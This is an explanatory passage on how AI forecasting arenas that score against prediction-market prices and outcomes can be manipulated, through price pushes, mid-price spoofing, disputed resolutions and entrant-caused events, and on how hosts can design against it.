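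Honest rivals who also report 0.60 gain just as much as the attacker. The push harms those who trusted the price. A rival who reported 0.65, halfway between 0.60 and the price, would have an expected edge of only 0.0075, and one who copied the price would have none. In the example arena, which ranks by Brier score rather than edge, a push can affect the ranking only by misleading agents that look up the price.

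An entrant gains more from pushing a market's price when forecasts are scored against that price, as intermediate forecasts are at Numinous. If the score is the squared distance from the price, an entrant who forecasts 0.70 and then moves the price there gets a perfect score, while honest rivals who forecast 0.60 get a penalty of 0.01.

The cost of a push depends on how many people are trading. Suppose other traders offer 50,000 contracts at prices between 0.60 and 0.70. An attacker who buys them all at an average of 0.65, when each is worth 0.60, expects to lose about $2,500. For a forecaster who reports 0.60, this adds 0.01/400 = 0.000025 to the season's average edge. Gaining 0.001 would take 40 such pushes and cost $100,000, far more than most arena prizes.

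Manipulating the price can cost almost nothing in a quiet market, especially if the host records the mid-price. If the best offer to buy is at 0.55 and the best offer to sell is at 0.65, the mid-price is 0.60. An offer to buy ten contracts at 0.64 raises the mid-price to 0.645 without a trade. If somebody accepts the offer, the attacker's expected loss is $0.40.

Foresight Arena's preference for heavily traded markets reduces this risk. Volume is an imperfect measure, because one person can trade under several names. Fortune (2024) reported that a trader with four Polymarket usernames made about $40 million on the US presidential election. The case shows that four accounts may represent one opinion, though it doesn't show manipulation. A host should also check how much money it would take to move the price by, say, five points.

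Averaging the price over time greatly reduces the effect of short pushes. If an attacker raises the price from 0.60 to 0.70 for one minute, the hourly average rises to only about 0.602, and the median doesn't change. The host could also choose the recording time at random after the deadline, so the attacker doesn't know when to act.

An average reacts slowly to real news, however, so the problem of out-of-date prices returns. If the price jumps from 0.40 to 0.90 halfway through the hour, the average is 0.65, and an agent that copies the latest price has an expected edge of 0.0625 if 0.90 is right. The host can avoid this by calculating the edge only on questions whose price moved by ten points or less during the hour, although a determined attacker could then exclude a question by moving its price.

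### Disputed outcomes

A market that resolves incorrectly does more damage than one with a wrong price. In March 2025, Polymarket had a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. CoinDesk (2025) reported that the probability of Yes rose from 9% to 100% between March 24 and 25, although there was no official agreement. The market resolved as Yes.

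Polymarket settles its markets through UMA. Anyone can propose an outcome by depositing a bond, which was $750 in this case, and anyone can challenge the proposal. Holders of UMA's tokens vote on disputed proposals. Many users suspected that a large holder had swung this vote. ForkLog, citing the journalist Colin Wu, reported an allegation that one holder had used three accounts to cast 5 million tokens, or 25% of the votes. A quarter of the votes can decide the result when the other holders disagree.

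A forecast of 0.09 on that question would have scored about 0.01 if the market had resolved as No, but it resolved as Yes, so the forecast scored 0.83. In a 400-question season, the difference would worsen an agent's average score by about 0.002. An arena prize is a weak motive for attacking such a vote, but traders with millions of dollars at stake have a strong one, and their attacks also damage the arena's results.

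Other disputes come from unclear wording, without any attacker. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute in June 2026 over whether an interim agreement counted as a "permanent" peace. An agent could have predicted the agreement correctly and still been wrong about how voters would interpret that word. By late October 2026, Polymarket had investigated dozens of election-related cases, according to Utah Public Radio's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026), though some may not have involved a wrong price or outcome.

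Arenas that automatically copy market outcomes also copy any mistakes in them. CrunchDAO relies on the final market price, regardless of what produced it. Foresight Arena reads Polymarket's recorded outcome from a blockchain. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov present this as a way to prevent the organiser from manipulating results, but they acknowledge that their arena inherits the security of Polymarket's resolution process. If Polymarket records a wrong outcome, Foresight Arena's scores will also be wrong.

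Metaculus, by contrast, decides every outcome at its own discretion. It can correct an obvious mistake or annul a question, but entrants have to trust its judgement. If it corrects an outcome after announcing the winners, it doesn't normally change the prizes.

The example arena could use the market's outcome by default and have a person check every disputed question against the original criteria. The host should annul a question only if those criteria don't settle the answer, and should publish this rule before the season. If a dispute alone were enough to annul a question, entrants could improve their averages for the price of a bond. For example, an entrant who forecast 0.90 for an event that didn't happen would score 0.81 on that question, and dropping it would improve an average of about 0.150 by nearly 0.002.

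### Events that an entrant can cause

Sometimes an entrant can make a forecast come true. For example, a question might ask whether a small software project will release a new version this month, and one of the project's programmers might have an agent in the arena. If an honest forecast would be 0.30, forecasting 1 and then releasing the new version improves the expected score on that question from 0.21 to 0. This improves the average over 400 questions by only 0.0005, so the programmer would need about 12 such questions to gain 0.006.

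A bet on the same event can be a much stronger motive. It also makes some questions dangerous for people outside the arena, such as whether a named person will be attacked or a particular building will burn down. A host should exclude these questions even if a market already offers them, because the arena's prize and publicity could increase the incentive to cause harm.

For ordinary questions, the host can ask how many people would have to cooperate to change the outcome, and how much they would lose. A national inflation figure is harder to influence than the number of posts on one person's account. The host can also stop entrants from earning points on events they control or have inside knowledge of, though it will often have to rely on them to disclose the connection.

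Strict question selection makes an arena less useful for finding out where AI forecasts add something new. Busy markets on major events are hard to manipulate, but thousands of traders have already studied those events. A good agent may have more to contribute on a local election or an obscure product launch, where the market is thin or doesn't exist. A host can include such questions in a separate ranking without cash prizes, which gives people less reason to interfere with them.
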